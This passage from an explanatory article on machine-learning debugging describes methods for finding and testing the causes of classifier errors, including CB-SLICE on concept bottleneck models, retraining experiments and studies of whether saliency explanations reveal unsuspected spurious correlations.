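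This score measures how sensitive the answer is to a concept the model is unsure about, which is not exactly how much the concept contributes to the error. If the model were 99% sure that the bird was medium-sized and 90% sure that it was a waterbird, correcting the size would still change the answer. But the correction would get a weight of only 1%, and the score would drop to about 0.015 bits. The score can therefore be low for concepts that the model gets confidently wrong. A more direct measure would be the number of errors that disappear when each concept is set to its true value.

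CB-SLICE next groups the errors by the selected concepts. It converts each concept probability to log odds and fits Gaussian clusters, much as Domino does with CLIP embeddings. Two extra terms in the objective favor clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. Small birds that the model predicts to be medium-sized should therefore be grouped together.

To describe a cluster, CB-SLICE intervenes on each concept again and measures how much the image's probability of belonging to the cluster changes. The concepts with the largest effects become the cluster's keywords. The keywords therefore identify what puts an image in the cluster, which could differ from what makes the model's answer wrong. For each keyword, CB-SLICE also reports whether the model predicted the concept as present and whether that prediction was correct.

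Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with two known error slices each. In the table, the first number is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the known one. All figures are averages over five runs on models whose two parts were trained together.

| Data | Known error slices | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
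| Waterbirds | landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| CelebA | blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| MNIST-Sum | pairs of ones not in red, pairs of twos | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

CB-SLICE did best on all four, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The concept labels include the traits that define the known slices, such as blond hair or an indoor setting, so the model had learned to recognise them. CB-SLICE also groups only errors, and Konforti and colleagues think this explains much of its advantage. A rare group can make up a large share of the errors, so leaving out the correct answers makes the slices purer. But without the correct answers, a slice doesn't show how often the model fails on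 such images, as in the zebra example. In Waterbirds, for instance, the model was right on about 80% of landbirds on water.

The method is most useful for showing which part of the model went wrong, which an ordinary slice discovery method can't do. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, one slice contained images in which the encoder had read a 3 on the right as a 2, so the label predictor gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another slice, the encoder recognised both ones, but the label predictor got the sum wrong because pairs of ones that weren't red were rare in training. The first problem calls for more varied images of threes, and the second for more examples of the rare combination.

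The CelebA test also shows that descriptions drawn from outside models of images and text can mislead. The classifier predicted a person's sex from a photograph, and one slice contained women it had classified as men. Two methods that rely on such outside models described this slice differently. Bias-to-Text, which describes failures in keywords, produced "native", and Domino produced "man". "Man" repeats the classifier's wrong answer, and "native" could lead a developer to attribute the errors to the women's ethnicity. However, the slice didn't match either of the known ones, so there was no recorded answer to check CB-SLICE's own keywords against.

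Even a sound concept intervention doesn't show why the encoder got the concept wrong. If changing "medium size" corrects the answer, the label predictor depends on that value, but the encoder may have predicted the wrong size because of the lake behind the bird or because the bird was close to the camera. This is the same question as in the grass and shape example, now about the concept instead of the class. When the encoder and label predictor are trained together, a concept's probability can also carry information beyond what the concept's name describes.

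CB-SLICE explains only concept bottleneck models, and needs concept labels that are accurate and cover the relevant characteristics. A developer could train such a model on the same data as an ordinary classifier, or build one on top of an existing network, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. But the new model might make different errors, or the same errors for different reasons, so its explanations would be hypotheses about the original classifier that still needed testing.

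### Retraining on different data

Changing an image or a trained model's internal values can show what the model depends on, but not why it learned to depend on it. Researchers have to change the training data and retrain the model to find that out.

Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images in which each object had a background from a random class, so the background gave no information about the label. On test images with random backgrounds, this network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs. On backgrounds without objects, its accuracy was about 15%, compared with 11% for guessing. It was less accurate than the other network on the original photographs, whose backgrounds are usually helpful.

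This is good evidence that the first network learned to use backgrounds because they were associated with classes in the training data. Some of the 17.3 points may instead come from the second network's training on cut-and-pasted images. A network trained on objects pasted onto same-class backgrounds would be a fairer comparison.

The right comparison depends on what changes in the data:

- Adding examples also increases the amount of data, so a developer should compare the result with adding the same number of other examples, as in the HiBug2 test with random images.
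- Removing examples, such as InfEmbed's slice opponents, calls for a comparison with a model retrained without an equal number of random images from the same classes.
- Reweighting keeps the same images but makes some count for more. Every characteristic that accompanies the chosen one then counts for more as well. In the wildlife data, for example, giving extra weight to snow would also give extra weight to distant animals.

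Training is partly random, so two networks trained on the same data will differ in some of their errors. A small improvement is weak evidence that a change helped unless it appears in several runs.

Suppose a classifier misses 30% of cows on beaches and 10% of cows on grass. A developer thinks the training data has too few beaches, adds 500 photographs of cows on beaches and retrains the classifier. It now misses 15% on beaches and 5% on grass. Both rates have halved, so the classifier may simply have become more likely to label images "cow", in which case it will also mistake more horses for cows. If the shortage of beaches had been the specific problem, the miss rate on beaches should have fallen much more sharply than the rate on grass. Retraining with 500 photographs of cows on grass instead would help to distinguish these explanations.

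A successful repair is therefore evidence for a cause only to the extent that it would have failed if the cause were something else. On Waterbirds, for instance, a repair that used none of LADDER's hypotheses worked as well as LADDER's. A failed repair doesn't rule out the cause, because the developer may have added too few examples or trained for too short a time.

A repair can also hide a dependence instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues examined two versions of a classifier for toxic comments. In the original, words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities counted as signs of toxicity, and developers had trained the other, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. Fitting Debiased-BERT with a sparse last layer showed that such words now counted as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to comments that this sparse version had correctly labelled toxic changed its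 answer to "not toxic" in 74% of cases. The standard Debiased-BERT, without the sparse layer, labelled 62% of the same altered comments as not toxic. These results suggest that retraining had reversed the dependence, but the three examples in the paper had scores barely above the cut-off, so it would be useful to know how often an unrelated word has the same effect.

### When nobody suspects the cause

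All these tests need a candidate cause. Developers often look for one with *post-hoc explanations*, such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. In the mole study, for example, heat maps highlighted the ink, but Winkler and colleagues already suspected it and knew where to look.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they don't already suspect. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, they tagged every training image of a child who had not reached puberty.

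To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer changed to the class that had carried the signal in training. They classified a network as relying on the signal if the answer changed this way more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

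They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of network. When the signal was known and visible, saliency maps and a method that tests named concepts could detect the network's reliance on the tag or the stripes. These methods did less well with the blur. A developer who didn't suspect a signal might have only images without it, and on those images none of the methods could reliably reveal the problem. The saliency methods also falsely indicated that normal networks relied on a signal.

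The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw explanations for a classifier of dog breeds and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped people detect these signals unless they had been told about them, and even then only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals.

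*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious signal is unknown. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same task. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations of networks that rely on a spurious signal with explanations of networks that don't. A measurable difference between the two would show that the explanations contain relevant information, but a developer without a normal network for comparison might still be unable to recognise the problem.
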